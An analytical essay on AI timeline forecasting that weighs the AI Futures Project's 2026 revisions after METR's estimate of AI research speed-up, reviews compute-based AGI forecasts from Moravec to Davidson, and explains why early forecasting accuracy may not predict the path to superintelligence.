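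The November revision was arguably ordinary good practice. Forecasters should change their minds when surprising evidence arrives, and anyone who follows dozens of quantities will see some events that had a 4% chance. Kokotajlo had also written in advance, in December 2025, that a reliable trend in coding uplift might make him rebuild the model around it, and that revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would count as evidence for shorter timelines. By August the group had a version of the model based on uplift, and revenue was growing faster than fourfold.

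The other interpretation is that the model had too little uncertainty. Its simulations vary the inputs but all use the same equations, so they leave out the chance that the equations are wrong. The forecasters' adjusted dates did allow for much faster progress. Kokotajlo, for instance, gave a 10% chance of an AC by January 2027. The model allowed too little uncertainty about how much AI was already speeding up research, which nobody outside the companies could measure well.

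A surprise of this size should also reduce trust in the model. Suppose that in August a forecaster was 80% sure the model was sound and thought a speed-up of 1.7 had a 30% chance if it wasn't. If the model is sound, the chance is 4%. After seeing the speed-up, the forecaster should be only about 35% sure of the model (0.032 ÷ 0.092). The 80% and 30% are invented, but trust in the model should clearly fall. Keeping only the simulations that match the new data, as the group did for one of its November estimates, updates the model's inputs but doesn't change trust in its equations.

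All this assumes the speed-up was real. At the low end of METR's range, AI would have contributed a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, which would have been much less at odds with the August model. Tadepalli thinks the lower end is more realistic. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the best current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies AI makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. By contrast, if AI made each researcher at Anthropic seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. However, the OpenAI figure leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, and it describes a different company from Anthropic.

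On balance, the group was right to move its dates earlier, but the August model was overconfident unless METR's central estimate is much too high. There are also signs that the group had been reacting too slowly. All three of its 2026 updates moved earlier, and a forecaster who makes full use of the evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision. Three updates are a small sample, however, and Tadepalli suspects that the wider reaction to METR's report was too strong, with people updating readily on alarming evidence and ignoring reassuring news such as Google DeepMind catching up with its rivals.

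### Older forecasts based on computing power

Some forecasters have tried to predict when AGI will arrive by estimating how much computing power the human brain uses, or how much it would take to train something like it, and then asking when developers would have that much.

| Forecaster | Made in | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | 2010 |
| Hans Moravec, revised | 1999 | 2040 |
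| Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg | About 2000 | Late 2020s |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2020 | 2050 |
| Tom Davidson | 2023 | 2040 |

The AI Futures Project thinks this record is surprisingly good, especially compared with what most people expected at the time. But Moravec's first date was wrong, and the other forecasts are still unresolved. Kurzweil and Legg may prove closest, although they used a cruder method than Cotra or Davidson. The same basic idea has produced dates 40 years apart, so if one of them is right, the method alone wouldn't explain why.

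Cotra is a careful forecaster whose views have changed a lot. Her 2020 report gave a median of 2050 for AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. In 2026, she wrote that if Anthropic's acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year.

Davidson's model predicted AGI in 2040 with the settings he chose. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with updated inputs the same model gives a median date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The faster progress shows that his inputs were wrong, but it doesn't test the model's equations. Even if AGI arrives in 2030, the model's forecast of a three-year takeoff could still be wrong. The takeoff is measured from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and it is hard to say whether AI has already passed that point.

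### Why early accuracy doesn't carry over

Two forecasters who agree on every date up to full coding automation would have identical scores so far, even if one expects the rest of the path to ASI to take one year and the other expects twenty. They would disagree about how quickly research gets harder, how fast AI's research taste improves, and whether skill at research carries over to other work, and most benchmarks don't measure any of these.

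A SAR would also change how AI research is done. Up to now people have directed the research with AI's help, so forecasters could do well by extending trends in spending, chips and algorithms. After a SAR, AI would do the research, and progress would depend on a feedback loop that has so far been weak or absent. A forecaster's past success is some evidence of good judgment, but they could have succeeded without understanding that loop.

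Early results can still help forecast later transitions when the same cause affects both. In the AI Futures Model, for example, a fast takeoff is more likely if the Automated Coder (AC) milestone arrives early. But that link is partly an assumption, and no takeoff has yet been observed to test it.

Scoring these forecasts will probably also get harder. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Since August, the AI Futures Project has also assumed in its forecasts that companies advance as fast as is technically feasible. If a SAR arrives later than forecast, it could be difficult for outsiders to tell whether the group was wrong or companies chose to wait.
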